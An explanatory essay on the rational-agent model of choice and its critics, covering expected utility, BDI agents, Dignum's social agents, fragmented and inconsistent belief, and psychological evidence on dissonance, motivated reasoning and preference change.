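# Bounded, Inconsistent and Socially Motivated Agents as Alternatives to the Rational-Agent Model

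## What does the rational-agent model assume, and what do its critics object to?

The rational-agent model is a theory of choice used in economics, political science and artificial intelligence. A rational agent has consistent beliefs and preferences and chooses the action with the highest expected utility. An action's expected utility is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The agent can be a shopper, a firm, a robot or a computer program. Social scientists use the model to predict how people will respond to a price or a law, while engineers use it to specify what a machine should do.

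Critics of the rational-agent model point out that people hold conflicting beliefs, stop looking once an option is good enough, and turn down money when an offer seems unfair. Models of bounded rationality address decisions made with limited time, information and computing power. Social-agent models add roles, norms, values and identity to the agent's own goals. How much of the rational-agent model these alternatives displace depends on what it assumes, which is less than many of its critics and some of its defenders think.

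### Three assumptions and one formula

Virginia Dignum, a computer scientist and persistent critic of the rational-agent model, reduces it to three assumptions: agents hold consistent beliefs, they have preferences over the outcomes of actions, and they optimise, taking the action that is best given those beliefs and preferences. *Relational Artificial Intelligence* (Dignum, 2022) describes such an agent as one that picks the best available means to a given end and whose choices agree with its wants.

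All three assumptions appear in the formula for expected utility:

$$EU(a) = \sum_{s} P(s \mid a)\, U(s)$$

Here *a* is an action and *s* ranges over its possible outcomes. *P*(*s* | *a*) represents the agent's beliefs as the probability of outcome *s* if the agent takes action *a*. *U*(*s*) represents its preferences as the utility of that outcome. The agent then optimises by choosing the action with the highest expected utility.

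Suppose someone can take €50 for certain, or a gamble that pays €100 with probability 0.6 and nothing otherwise. If every euro is worth the same to them, the certain option scores 50 and the gamble scores 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 0 = 60, so a rational agent gambles. Now suppose that for another person the value of money grows only with its square root, so the second €50 adds less than the first. The certain option then scores about 7.07 and the gamble 0.6 × 10 = 6, so a rational agent takes the €50, and both people satisfy the model. Berg and Gigerenzer (2010), in *As-If Behavioral Economics*, trace this curved scale of value to the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli, who used a logarithmic curve to explain why people will not stake a fortune on a gamble whose average payout is infinite.

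The utilities need not exist in anyone's head, because decision theorists derive them from preferences that obey certain axioms. One axiom, completeness, requires an agent to rank any two options or be indifferent between them. Another, transitivity, requires an agent who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. The statistician Leonard Savage supplied a fuller set of axioms for choice under uncertainty and proved that an agent who obeys them chooses as though maximising expected utility for some probabilities and utilities.

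In artificial intelligence, "rational" has a looser meaning. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023), in *(Ir)rationality in AI*, surveyed the field and found no unified definition. They borrow a scheme from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook that distinguishes between matching humans and matching an ideal, and between judging a system's reasoning and judging only its behaviour. In that textbook, perfect rationality means maximising expected utility with every action. This is impossible in most environments, so researchers also work with weaker targets, such as Herbert Simon's bounded rationality.

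### Selfishness is an extra assumption

*Homo economicus* is a rational agent that cares only about its own payoff. The English name, "economic man", comes from nineteenth-century critics of John Stuart Mill. Mill had written that political economy considers man solely as a being who desires to possess wealth, and he called this an "arbitrary definition of man".

The axioms do not require an agent to be selfish. They restrict how an agent's preferences relate to one another, but not what it prefers. Suppose someone must choose between keeping €10 while a stranger gets nothing and an option that gives each of them €6. A selfish agent compares 10 with 6 and keeps the €10. Another agent values each euro the stranger gets at three quarters of a euro of its own, so it compares 10 with 6 + 0.75 × 6 = 10.5 and shares. Both agents have consistent preferences and choose the option with the larger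 total. Experiments in which people sacrifice money for fairness are therefore evidence against *homo economicus*, but not against the three assumptions.

The economists Ken Binmore and Avner Shaked have argued that standard theory can accommodate concern for others, against colleagues who present it as a break with that theory. Berg and Gigerenzer accept this in principle but add that a model with generous agents can't also keep the usual welfare theorems, which economists use to argue that competitive markets produce efficient outcomes. Those theorems assume that people affect one another only through prices, and that assumption fails once one person's utility depends on what another consumes.

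### Agents that solve problems and agents that explain societies

Computer scientists needed a version of the model that a program could run. A classic one is the BDI agent, which reasons with explicit beliefs, desires and intentions and draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of intention. *Agentifying Agentic AI* (Dignum and Dignum, 2025) defines beliefs as the agent's information about the world, desires as its goals, and intentions as the desires it has committed to pursue.

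The distinctive feature of a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent is its commitment to a plan. A BDI program for booking flights updates its beliefs about available seats, adopts the goal of booking a seat to Paris, makes a plan and follows it until it succeeds or finds the goal unattainable. It can stop once it has searched every reasonably direct route, so it never books a trip from Amsterdam to Paris via Rome. Such an agent usually works with goals instead of numerical utilities, and it does not reconsider everything at every step. It is still similar to the rational agent, because its beliefs should be coherent and its actions should serve its goals.

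Researchers use agents of this kind for two different purposes. They build multi-agent systems to solve practical problems. Dignum and Dignum describe a delivery network in which each truck has its own agent. When a new package comes in, every agent calculates what the delivery would cost given its truck's position and planned route, and the lowest bid wins. Researchers use agent-based models, which are more common in the social sciences, for explanation. They give many simulated individuals simple rules and study what the whole population does.

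Researchers use the belief-desire-intention (BDI) design both to explain human thinking and to build practical tools. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) places it in cognitive science, where researchers build agents to model human thinking, and contrasts it with the engineer's view of an agent as a tool for routine tasks. *POSIM* (2026), which simulates public opinion on social media, is a recent example of the explanatory use. It adds emotional arousal and cognitive biases to BDI and uses a large language model for reasoning. Each simulated user moves from perception to belief, desire, intention and action, and the system records every stage for researchers to inspect.

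The rational-agent model is more open to criticism when it is used to simulate people than when it is used to build working software. A truck agent that bids its cost correctly works even if no haulier thinks that way. But a simulation of angry social media users will give false results if it misrepresents how people think. The two uses overlap, since governments act on the output of simulations, and video game characters are working software that must pass for human.

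### Sociality in place of rationality

Dignum proposes "sociality" as the leading principle of agency where rationality now stands. A social agent, in her account, has six features:

- It can hold inconsistent beliefs when these fit its identity or cultural background. Some beliefs come from ideology or culture and not from observation.
- It fills several roles at once and pursues goals that seem incompatible, such as comfort and environmental friendliness, or riches and philanthropy.
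- Its preferences result from its actions as well as causing them. They change over time, and their order depends on the role that the agent is filling.
- Its motives go beyond its own wealth to altruism, fairness and justice, and to the wish to avoid later regret.
- It recognises when it has reached a reasonable threshold and has no need to increase utility further.
- It understands how identity, culture and values influence action, and uses this understanding to decide whom to trust and deal with.

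These features conflict with different assumptions of the rational-agent model. Conflicting beliefs violate the assumption of consistency. Preferences that change with a person's role, or form only after the person acts, undermine the assumption that a fixed ranking exists before the choice. A person who stops searching once an option is good enough does not optimise, although stopping early may be optimal if the modeller counts the time, effort and money that further search would take. Altruism and fairness contradict only the narrower model of *homo economicus*, which assumes that people are self-interested.

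Aversion to regret can conflict with the standard axioms, because an agent that judges what it got by what it passed up may rank two options differently depending on what else was on offer. The feature about culture and trust on Dignum's list is consistent with the model, since a rational agent could hold accurate beliefs about how culture shapes conduct and choose its partners accordingly. Here Dignum is asking for those beliefs to cover a richer subject matter.

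### How the critique developed

The argument began in 2013 as a complaint about engineering, when the computer scientist Gal Kaminka observed in *Curing Robot Autism* that robots out of the box behave wrongly around people and other robots. Programmers fix this at great expense by writing rules for the task at hand, which do not carry over to the next task. Kaminka called instead for general building blocks that would let a robot recognise other agents, work out their internal states, measure how those agents differ from itself, and act on the differences. His precedent was research on teamwork, in which Nicholas Jennings and Milind Tambe had replaced task-specific coordination rules with general teamwork software. A robot with all four of Kaminka's components could still maximise expected utility.

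A year later, Frank Dignum, Hofstede and Prada (2014) went further in *From Autistic to Social Agents* and rejected adding social modules to a BDI core. They argued that people are fundamentally social and that this affects all their reasoning. They took four basic motives from the psychologist David McClelland: achievement, power, affiliation (the wish for good relations with others) and avoidance. In their view, most BDI agents use only the practical side of achievement.

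Their main example concerns academic reviewers with a deadline of 25 November. Reviewing takes a lot of time and there is almost no penalty for lateness, so reviewers who weighed costs against benefits would often be late. The authors hold that reviewers generally comply because the deadline is a norm and because they want to be respectable members of the committee. A partner's admission to hospital excuses a delay, but a party does not. The example appeals to common experience and includes no count of late reviews. The wish to be respectable also looks much like a preference. The authors keep beliefs, goals and plans in their scheme for occasions that call for deliberation.

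In *Agents are Dead. Long live Agents!*, Virginia Dignum and Frank Dignum (2020) criticised the assumption of rationality itself. They argued that the rational-agent model suits strategic choices, where all the information is at hand or easy to gather, but fits badly with conduct that rests on split-second decisions, habits, social conventions and power structures. They added that nobody can optimise a utility function when neither the function nor the criteria are fully known.

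They also complained that after more than 25 years in the field they could point to very few real applications. Programs written in BDI languages became convoluted when applied to real problems, and the standard platforms offered no help with moving a character's body in video games, which had seemed an ideal use because their characters have goals. The paper proposes an architecture that starts from the social context instead of goals. It also shortens the list of features to five, dropping trust and adding learning from observation.

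Virginia Dignum's 2022 paper then extended the critique from description to ethics, with an ideal of AI built on relations between people. Most recently, Dignum and Dignum have partly reversed direction by recommending BDI architectures and game theory to the builders of language-model agents, which are large language models set up to make decisions or take actions. They object that these systems have no explicit beliefs or commitments, and that an observer can only infer the agents' intentions from what they do.

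They still call for social norms, which they think matter most when people break them for a good reason, as when a driver speeds because his partner is about to give birth. But in 2020 they were objecting to a model of agency that they found too thin, whereas their target in 2025 is a generation of systems with no explicit model at all. They now come closer to saying that the rational-agent model is incomplete than that it should be abandoned.

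### Three charges that need different evidence

Critics in this literature mix three objections to the rational-agent model. The first is that it describes people inaccurately, which experiments on human behaviour can test. The second is that machines built on it work poorly in social settings, which engineers could test by comparing assistants built on the model with assistants built on an alternative. The third is that the model is the wrong ideal. Whether that is true depends partly on whether people who depart from the model fare worse, and partly on ethical arguments that experiments can't settle.

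None of these objections entails another. Amos Tversky, Daniel Kahneman and Richard Thaler did as much as anyone to document how people depart from the axioms, yet for years they defended the axioms as the standard of good choice. Tversky and Kahneman wrote in 1986 that the analysis of how people choose should be separate from the analysis of how they ought to choose. Thaler compared departures from the axioms to optical illusions, which "demonstrate the need for rulers". An accurate model of human conduct might also be a bad design for a machine. For example, few travellers would want an automated booking agent that held contradictory beliefs about departure times because of cultural loyalty.

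### Parsimony and "as if"

Although Dignum proposes an alternative, she grants that the rationality assumption is parsimonious, applies to a very broad range of situations and generates hypotheses that evidence can refute and has sometimes confirmed. She credits it with a combination of generality and predictive power that other approaches lack. These strengths matter because a model with identity, culture, emotion, values and shifting preferences gives the modeller something to adjust for nearly every result. Dignum also accepts that a full synthesis of the relevant psychology, sociology and philosophy quickly becomes intractable. She recommends simpler versions for particular purposes, which is sensible but leaves open which features a modeller can safely drop.

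The economist Milton Friedman defended the model more aggressively. Critics had long complained that economics treats man as selfish and as "a lightning calculator of pleasures and pains". Friedman (1953) replied in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* that a theory should be judged by its predictions, not by the realism of its assumptions. His best-known example, quoted in the online magazine Evonomics, is the expert billiard player. One can predict the player's shots by supposing that he knows the formulas for the paths of the balls and solves them instantly. Nobody believes that he does, but a player who could not somehow reach essentially the same result would not be an expert.

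The billiards analogy answers the objection that nobody can optimise an unknown utility function, since the billiard player need not know the formulas either. But it works only where something weeds out poor performers, as practice does in billiards and competition does to some degree among firms. People choose a career or a spouse a few times at most, and Berg and Gigerenzer observe that people making such decisions know only a tiny part of their options and the consequences. Berg and Gigerenzer also cite the economist Chris Starmer, who noticed that Friedman and Savage relied on a tacit picture of mental processes to justify leaving mental processes out of economics.

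The argument that agents behave "as if" they were rational is of little use to engineers. A robot's designer has to supply an actual procedure, however an observer might describe the results. A simulation meant to explain why opinion shifted has to get the causes right as well as the totals.

### When does a wider utility function become empty?

The remaining defence is to put whatever people care about into the utility function. If reviewers value their standing on the committee, adding standing to the function makes their punctuality rational again. Much of behavioural economics takes this approach. The economist Matthew Rabin described psychology as helping to find the true form of the function, and economists who study fairness have added terms for having more or less than others.

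Berg and Gigerenzer welcome behavioural economists' interest in social motives but reject their method. They argue that behavioural economists promised realism but then described people as solving an even harder optimisation problem than before. Someone facing an unfair offer would have to score every available allocation on their own payoff, on being ahead and on being behind, then weight and add the scores and pick the allocation with the highest total. Few people would recognise this as how they decide. The explanation also risks being circular, because the economist infers a positive weight on fairness from a participant's rejection of a low offer and then cites that weight as the reason for the rejection.

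Adding terms to a model also improves its fit to existing data, whether or not the model is right. Berg and Gigerenzer illustrate this with choices between gambles. Cumulative prospect theory, a descendant of expected utility theory that reshapes both payoffs and probabilities, has five adjustable parameters. When researchers tuned these to the majority's choices in 100 pairs of gambles, the theory matched 99 percent of those choices. With parameters from an earlier study, it predicted 75 percent. The priority heuristic, which compares gambles on one feature at a time and has no adjustable parameters, predicted 85 percent. Gigerenzer helped devise the heuristic, so he is not a neutral party, and the comparison concerns risk, not fairness. Still, the drop from 99 to 75 percent suggests that a model's fit to the data used to tune it can overstate how well it predicts new data.

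Reducing all goods to a single sum creates a further difficulty, because the usual utility functions imply that enough of one good can make up for the loss of nearly any amount of another. In Berg and Gigerenzer's example, some quantity of ice cream would compensate for losing almost all of one's time with a grandmother. People often set limits that nothing can offset. For example, a buyer who refuses any house under 2,000 square feet rules out most of the market immediately, whereas fully comparing 20 houses on six features would require 6 × (20 × 19 / 2) = 1,140 trade-offs. Such a rule can be perfectly consistent, but it violates the assumption that every loss can be compensated.

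Widening the utility function is still legitimate, and the wider function keeps its content as long as some possible choice would contradict it. If a modeller adds respectability to the reviewers' utility and gives it a high weight because most reviews arrived on time, the model explains punctuality only by a taste for punctuality. But if the modeller sets the weight using data from one conference, and predicts that reviewers at the next will be late more often when the committee cannot see their names, the prediction can turn out to be wrong. Binmore and Shaked ask for something similar. They want modellers to estimate the parameters from existing data, state where the theory applies, and predict data that were not used to build it.

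The rational-agent model rules nothing out if the modeller can redescribe outcomes at will. Someone who picks A over B, B over C and C over A violates transitivity, but the violation disappears if "A when the alternative was B" and "A when the alternative was C" count as different outcomes. With such redescriptions, any sequence of choices maximises some utility function.

### Does inconsistency cost anything?

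The textbook argument for treating the axioms as an ideal is that people who violate them can lose money. A person who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each swap and end up with the option they started with, but less money. When the economist Maurice Allais gave Savage a pair of choices between gambles, Savage's answers violated his own theory. On reflection, he changed his answers to fit the axioms.

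Berg and Gigerenzer think he had no need to. They argue that Thaler's comparison with optical illusions fails because a ruler can show that two lines are equal, but no independent instrument can show that a choice between gambles is mistaken. They add that perception itself relies on informed guesses. People see converging lines in a photograph as parallel railway tracks, for example, and would be worse off if they saw more literally. Berg and Gigerenzer also knew of no study finding that people who violate the axioms earn less, live shorter lives or are less happy. They would judge a way of deciding by how well it suits its environment.

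There has since been evidence against that empirical claim. In a large experiment, *Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2014) tested whether people's choices are consistent with maximising any utility function. In each of 25 rounds, participants divided tokens between a blue and a red account along a randomly drawn budget line. A participant has no stable ranking of two divisions if they choose the first when they could have afforded the second with money to spare, and in another round choose the second when they could have afforded the first with money to spare. An increase of one standard deviation in consistency was associated with 15 to 19 percent more household wealth, and the association remained after the researchers controlled for a range of other factors.

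The result is a correlation, and the same habits of attention may produce both consistent answers and better saving. Still, critics can no longer say that nobody has found a link between inconsistency and worse outcomes. The result doesn't support the assumption that people are selfish, because a participant with consistently generous preferences would score as well as a selfish one.

Dignum traces the rational-agent ideal to a Western view of the individual as a reasoning mind, and contrasts it with feminist ethics of care and Ubuntu, an African philosophy that roots a person's identity in connection with others. She draws on the philosopher Thaddeus Metz, who bases human dignity on the capacity to relate to others communally rather than on the capacity for autonomy. One rule she takes from writing on clinical ethics would permit breaching an ethical principle if doing so is more likely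 than not to enhance communal relationships. An agent could follow that rule with perfectly consistent preferences. The dispute here is over what the preferences should be and who has a say in them, which the axioms don't specify.

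## How can an agent act sensibly on beliefs or goals that conflict?

People often manage without consistent beliefs or a single ranking of their preferences, and Virginia Dignum would let artificial social agents hold conflicting beliefs when these fit an identity or a culture. But an agent that believes both that a shop is open and that it is closed has no clear reason to go there or to stay at home. Logicians have proposed several ways for such an agent to keep reasoning. Whether these suit the conflicts Dignum has in mind depends on why the agent holds conflicting beliefs.

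### Why full consistency is out of reach

Suppose a person's beliefs concern 140 basic facts, each of which could be true or false independently of the others. There are 2<sup>140</sup>, or about 1.4 × 10<sup>42</sup>, possible combinations of true and false. The simplest test of consistency is to look for one combination that would make all the beliefs true. If the beliefs conflict, the search has to cover every combination, which would take a very fast supercomputer 20 billion years, according to *Resource Bounded Agents* in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The philosopher Christopher Cherniak used a calculation of this kind to argue against the idea that people ought to hold fully consistent beliefs.

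Comparing beliefs in pairs can miss conflicts, because three beliefs can conflict even when any two of them agree. The encyclopedia describes the combinations as pairs, but 140 beliefs form only 9,730 pairs, which any laptop could compare quickly.

Cleverer methods skip most of the combinations, and programs that use them solve many large practical problems. But these methods probably cannot be fast in every case. *Computational Complexity Theory*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a conjecture that some problems cannot be solved quickly even though a computer can check a proposed solution quickly. If the conjecture is true, testing beliefs for consistency is one of those problems.

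Leonard Savage saw a related difficulty in his own theory. *Bounded Rationality*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, quotes his example of a person who must bet on a remote digit of π. To comply fully with Savage's axioms, that person would have to compute the digit first, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Savage suspected that including the cost of thinking in the theory would lead to paradox, but he could not prove it.

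Some philosophers reply that consistency can remain an ideal for people to approximate, much as physicists begin with frictionless motion. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that physicists later add the friction, whereas philosophers often treat their results about ideal agents as final. Cherniak (1983) preferred a minimal standard of rationality that takes the structure of human memory into account.

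The preface paradox, which David Makinson published in 1965, suggests that inconsistent beliefs can be reasonable even for someone with unlimited computing power. Suppose a careful historian writes a book of 300 claims and believes each one. In the preface, she admits that the book contains at least one mistake, as such books always do. Her 301 beliefs cannot all be true, yet she has good grounds for each. If each claim has a 99 percent chance of being right and the errors are independent, the chance that all 300 are right is 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 5 percent.

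Those probabilities are consistent with one another, so a rational agent that holds degrees of belief avoids the paradox. Agents that simply accept or reject each claim, as BDI programs usually do, still face it. They need some restriction on combining the claims they accept into a single claim that all of them are true.

### How one contradiction spreads

In classical logic anything at all follows from a contradiction. The proof takes three lines:

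1. The shop is open, and the shop is not open.
2. The shop is open, or the moon is made of cheese. (This follows from the first half of line 1.)
3. The moon is made of cheese. (This follows from line 2 and the second half of line 1.)

If a program derived every consequence of its records, one conflicting entry would let it derive any claim at all, making its answers worthless. People don't reason like this, but the standard formal model of knowledge has the same weakness. As Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1995) explain in *Reasoning About Knowledge*, the model represents an agent by the set of situations, or "possible worlds", that it has not ruled out, and the agent knows whatever is true in all of them. No world makes both a claim and its negation true, so an agent that knows both must have ruled out every world. Every claim is then true in all the remaining worlds, because there are none,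 so the agent knows everything.

### Keeping conflicting beliefs apart

In *Logic for Equivocators*, the philosopher David Lewis describes his own inconsistent beliefs about the town of Princeton. He used to think that Nassau Street ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. By "roughly" he meant within 20 degrees, so any two of these beliefs could be true together, but not all three.

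Lewis explained that his beliefs had split into two overlapping fragments. In both, the street and the railway were parallel, but in one the street ran east–west and in the other the railway ran north–south. Each fragment was consistent, and he used different fragments in different situations.

Egan (2021), in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, describes how someone with these beliefs would behave. When asked which way is north while walking along Nassau Street, this Lewis points at right angles to the street. On the train, he points along the tracks. In both places he says that the street and the railway are parallel, and he walks at right angles to one to reach the other. Each of these actions makes sense on one of two maps. Egan borrows the philosopher Seth Yalcin's comparison of belief to an atlas, from which a person selects the map to steer by.

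Egan argues that giving the agent a single set of beliefs, and allowing that set to be inconsistent, would not explain the behaviour. Lewis acted as if he had one ordinary map of Princeton in some places and a different ordinary map in others. He did not choose directions at random or read up on exotic geometries, as someone might who thought the town had an impossible layout.

Fragments also determine which inferences are safe. In Lewis's account, a claim is true according to the whole body of beliefs if it is true according to at least one fragment. An inference from a single premise is always safe because it cannot mix fragments, but an inference from two premises may not be. "The street runs east-west" and "the railway runs north-south" together imply that the two are at right angles, but no fragment contains both premises, so Lewis never drew that conclusion. The proof about the moon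 fails at its first line for the same reason, because that line joins two claims from different fragments.

Computer scientists developed a formal version of this idea. Fagin and Halpern (1985), in *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning*, described an agent as a society of minds, each with its own cluster of beliefs. In the later book, Fagin and colleagues give agent *i* in state *s* several sets of possible worlds instead of one, and write the collection as *C<sub>i</sub>*(*s*). Each set *T* in it represents a frame of mind. The agent counts as knowing a claim φ, written *K<sub>i</sub>*φ, under this condition:

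$$K_i\varphi \text{ holds at } s \iff \text{some } T \in C_i(s) \text{ has } \varphi \text{ true at every } t \in T$$

Their example is a politician who in one frame of mind believes that a balanced budget is important, and in another believes that the government must spend far more. Under the definition, he believes both claims but not their conjunction, because he never holds both in the same frame of mind. He can also miss useful conclusions. If in one frame he believes that the budget must balance, and in another that balancing it requires higher taxes, he need not believe that taxes must rise.

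Local reasoning of this kind contains contradictions, but within a frame the agent still knows every logical truth and every consequence of what it knows there. Fagin and colleagues model the inferences that people fail to make separately, by saying that an agent explicitly knows a claim only if the claim follows from what it knows and the agent is also aware of it. A modeller could represent contradictory beliefs with awareness alone, by listing the claims in question, but the list would not explain how the conflict arose.

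The protection also depends on the frames staying separate. If the politician pooled them, no possible world would be consistent with them all, and he would again know everything. Later logicians looked for intermediate arrangements. *Complexity results for logics of local reasoning and inconsistent belief* (2005) studies an infinite series of logics that restrict, to varying degrees, how beliefs can be combined.

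Fragmentation can explain lapses as well as contradictions. A friend told Egan about going upstairs to check email on a desktop computer after a power cut had turned off the television. The friend knew that the computer needed electricity but failed to use that knowledge at the time. Different fragments may also guide different actions at once, as when a chess player makes expert moves while sincerely giving classmates terrible advice about their games.

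A modeller must therefore specify which fragment guides which behaviour, and in which circumstances. Egan warns that a model with enough small fragments would fit any behaviour and explain none of it. Expected utility theory has the same weakness when the modeller can redescribe outcomes freely. The hypothesis that Lewis uses one map on trains and another on Nassau Street avoids the problem, because asking him for directions on his next train journey could prove it wrong.

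### Tolerating a contradiction or tracing its source

Nuel Belnap's four-valued logic, from the 1970s, lets a single body of information contain a contradiction. Belnap was thinking of a computer that answers questions from a data bank with conflicting entries. The data bank may contain information that a claim is true, that it is false, both, or neither. Negation swaps true and false, so the negation of a claim marked "both" is also marked "both". An "or" statement counts as true if at least one of its parts does.

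Suppose the computer has been told both that the shop is open and that it is not. About the moon, it has been told only that it is not made of cheese. "The shop is open or the moon is made of cheese" then counts as true because its first part does, and "The shop is not open" also counts as true. But "The moon is made of cheese" is false, so the step from line 2 to line 3 of the proof is invalid, and the contradiction about the shop does not spread to unrelated claims.

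Belnap's logic lacks that step, which people need constantly. Someone who knows their keys are either on the hook or in a coat, and sees that they are not on the hook, looks in the coat. A program restricted to Belnap's logic can't draw this conclusion without the further assumption that its information about the hook is consistent. Lewis objects that the logic also permits joining a claim and its negation into an outright contradiction, and he never believed such a contradiction about Princeton. His own account seems to describe a person better, but a label that marks where reports disagree is clearly useful in a data bank compiled from unreliable reports.

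Other systems try to remove the conflict. A belief base is a list of claims that the agent holds explicitly, from which it derives everything else. When the list implies a contradiction, the agent finds the smallest groups of claims that conflict and gives up at least one claim from each group. Truth maintenance systems, which Jon Doyle introduced in 1979, also record the reasons for each belief. Suppose a travel program predicts arrival in Lyon by noon because the nine o'clock train is running, and infers that the train is running from the timetable. When the railway announces that the line is closed, the program traces the conflict to its assumption that the timetable is up to date, and retracts both that assumption and the noon arrival. It keeps its beliefs about the hotel because they have other reasons behind them.

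After such a repair the agent can use all of classical logic, including the inference about the keys. But it has no protection from a contradiction it has not noticed, and logic does not determine which belief it should give up. In the Princeton case, dropping any one of the three beliefs would have restored consistency. Lewis eventually decided that the street and the railway both ran roughly northeast–southwest, so two of his three beliefs had been wrong. A program that made the smallest repair would have produced a consistent but mistaken map of the town. For this reason designers usually rank beliefs by how well supported they are, so that the program gives up the weakest first.

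### Conflicts that people have a motive to keep

Lewis corrected his beliefs as soon as he put them together, and the friend in the power cut was embarrassed. Neither had anything to gain from the mistake. Dignum's social agent, by contrast, holds inconsistent beliefs because they suit its identity or background. Pointing out the conflict to such an agent, or giving it more memory, might change nothing. Models of fragmentation can represent both cases, but they do not include the social agent's motive for holding inconsistent beliefs.

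Leon Festinger's 1957 theory of cognitive dissonance is the best-known account of such a motive. Festinger proposed that people feel discomfort when their beliefs conflict with one another or with their conduct, and that they change whichever is easiest to change. In 1959 he and James Carlsmith had students spend an hour on tedious tasks, such as turning pegs. They then paid some students $1 or $20 to tell the next participant that the tasks were enjoyable. On a scale from −5 to +5, those paid $1 later rated the tasks 1.35 on average, those paid $20 rated them −0.05, and students who had told no lie rated them −0.45. Festinger and Carlsmith argued that $20 justified the lie, and that students paid only $1 reduced their discomfort by deciding that the tasks had not been so bad.

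A large replication of a related design casts doubt on this explanation. David Vaidis and colleagues (2024) coordinated 39 laboratories in 19 countries, with 4,898 participants. Some participants wrote an essay against their own views after the experimenter stressed that they were free to refuse, while others were given little choice. Dissonance theory predicts more change of opinion in the first group, because those participants can't blame the experimenter. The researchers found no significant difference. People who argued against their own views did shift towards the essay's position more than people who wrote on a neutral subject, but this could be because writing an argument makes it more persuasive to the writer.

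Dissonance theory would only partly support Dignum's description, because it predicts that people will try to get rid of a conflict once they feel it. The conflict that remains is often between a comfortable belief and the evidence, rather than between two beliefs. Designers of simulations still use the idea. In the HUMAT framework, for example, simulated people experience dissonance when their needs conflict.

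The economists George Akerlof and William Dickens (1982) built a formal model of how comfort influences belief. They assumed that people have preferences about what they believe as well as about the world, that people have some control over their beliefs, and that a belief persists once chosen. Their main example is a worker in a dangerous job.

Invented figures can illustrate the model. An accident would cost the worker €10,000 and has a 2 percent chance of happening next year, so the expected loss is €200. A safety device that goes on sale next year will prevent the accident and costs €120. The worker will buy it only if he believes the risk is above 1.2 percent, but holding that belief until the device goes on sale causes fear as bad as losing €100. If he acknowledges the risk and later buys the device, his total cost is 120 + 100 = €220. If he persuades himself that the job is safe, he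 feels no fear and buys nothing, so his expected cost is €200, which is €20 less.

A law requiring the device would reduce his cost to €120, since he could believe whatever he liked and still be safe. Akerlof and Dickens concluded that safety legislation can benefit workers who would not buy the equipment themselves. The usual model of well-informed workers does not predict this.

The worker still maximises utility, so the model keeps most of the rational-agent framework but drops the idea that beliefs serve only accuracy. It does not explain how the worker can know the true risk when deciding whether self-deception is worthwhile, and then stop knowing it. Separate fragments would be one way to explain this, although Akerlof and Dickens did not use them.

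### Does group identity distort reasoning?

Dignum's claim is more about identity than fear, and research on political reasoning tests it more directly. Dan Kahan and colleagues gave 1,111 American adults a table of results from an experiment. In one version, 223 people who used a skin cream improved and 75 got worse, while 107 non-users improved and 21 got worse. The proportions suggest that the cream does not work, since 75 percent of users improved compared with 84 percent of non-users, but the large number 223 gives the opposite impression. Another version used the same kind of table to show changes in crime in cities that had or had not banned people from carrying concealed handguns.

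Participants did better on the gun question when the right answer suited their politics. The gap was widest among those who were best with numbers. Kahan and colleagues concluded that skilled reasoners use their skill selectively to protect their group's views. If so, better education in statistics could make political disagreement worse.

That conclusion has not held up well. Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand (2023) found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large sample chosen to represent the American population. Their result counts against the idea that skill makes the bias worse, but it does not show that politics has no influence on reasoning.

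Such results are also hard to interpret, as Tappin, Rand and Gordon Pennycook argued in 2020. Liberals and conservatives start with different beliefs about gun control. Someone who already has reasons to think that bans work may sensibly check a table more carefully when it suggests otherwise, even if they have no wish to protect an identity. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to vary people's political motives without changing their earlier beliefs, which is difficult. Modellers who give their agents identity-protecting beliefs are therefore relying on a plausible mechanism whose strength nobody has measured well.

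### Preferences that follow choices

Dignum also says that preferences result from actions as well as causing them. Jack Brehm had tested this idea in 1956 by asking 225 women students to rate household goods, such as a toaster and a radio. Each student then chose one of two items to take home and rated all the goods again. On average, the chosen item's rating rose and the rejected item's fell, especially when the first ratings had been close. Brehm attributed these changes to dissonance, since the rejected item's attractions count against the choice and playing them down can make the owner feel better.

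For half a century psychologists treated this result as secure. Keith Chen and Jane Risen (2010) then showed that it could arise even if nobody's preferences changed. Ratings are imprecise, and a choice gives further information about what a person liked all along. Suppose that a student's real liking is 6 for the toaster and 4 for the radio, but she happens to rate both at 5 at first. She chooses the toaster because she prefers it, and her second ratings will on average be 6 and 4. The gap between her ratings has then grown from 0 to 2, although her liking has stayed the same.

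Chen and Risen confirmed the problem by having some participants rate the items twice before choosing. The choice could not have affected these ratings, yet ratings of the items participants later chose still rose relative to ratings of those they rejected. Brehm's original experiment therefore cannot show how much of the change came from choosing.

Later researchers used designs that avoid the objection. One approach compares people who choose between the two ratings with people who choose after both, and counts only the additional change in the first group. Hadar Enisman and colleagues (2021) combined 43 studies free of the statistical artefact and found an average effect of about 0.4 standard deviations. Tali Sharot and colleagues (2010) used a choice that carried no information about people's preferences. Participants believed they were choosing between two holiday destinations shown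 too briefly to see, but a computer assigned the result at random. They afterwards rated their supposed choice more highly, but not when they knew that the computer had chosen.

Choosing seems to change preferences moderately. This finding supports Dignum's description better than the evidence on political identity does. It also makes it harder to treat a person's choice as an accurate measure of what they wanted beforehand, adding to the better-known problem that preferences reverse over time.

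### Weighing goals and setting minimum standards

An agent can have conflicting goals and still be consistent. Dignum's example of a person who wants both comfort and environmental friendliness fits the expected-utility model easily if the person gives each goal a weight. Suppose a traveller rates three ways to travel from 0 to 10 on each goal. A flight gets 9 for comfort and 2 for the environment, a train gets 6 and 7, and a coach gets 3 and 9. With equal weights, the averages are 5.5, 6.5 and 6, so the traveller takes the train. The traveller would choose the flight, with 7.6, if comfort counted for four fifths, and the coach, with 7.8, if the environment did.

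Preferences that depend on a role work similarly to Lewis's fragments. The same person may weight comfort more heavily than the environment when travelling for work, and the environment more heavily on holiday, and be consistent within each role. The two sets of weights conflict only when both roles apply to the same journey, and the model then needs a rule for choosing between them.

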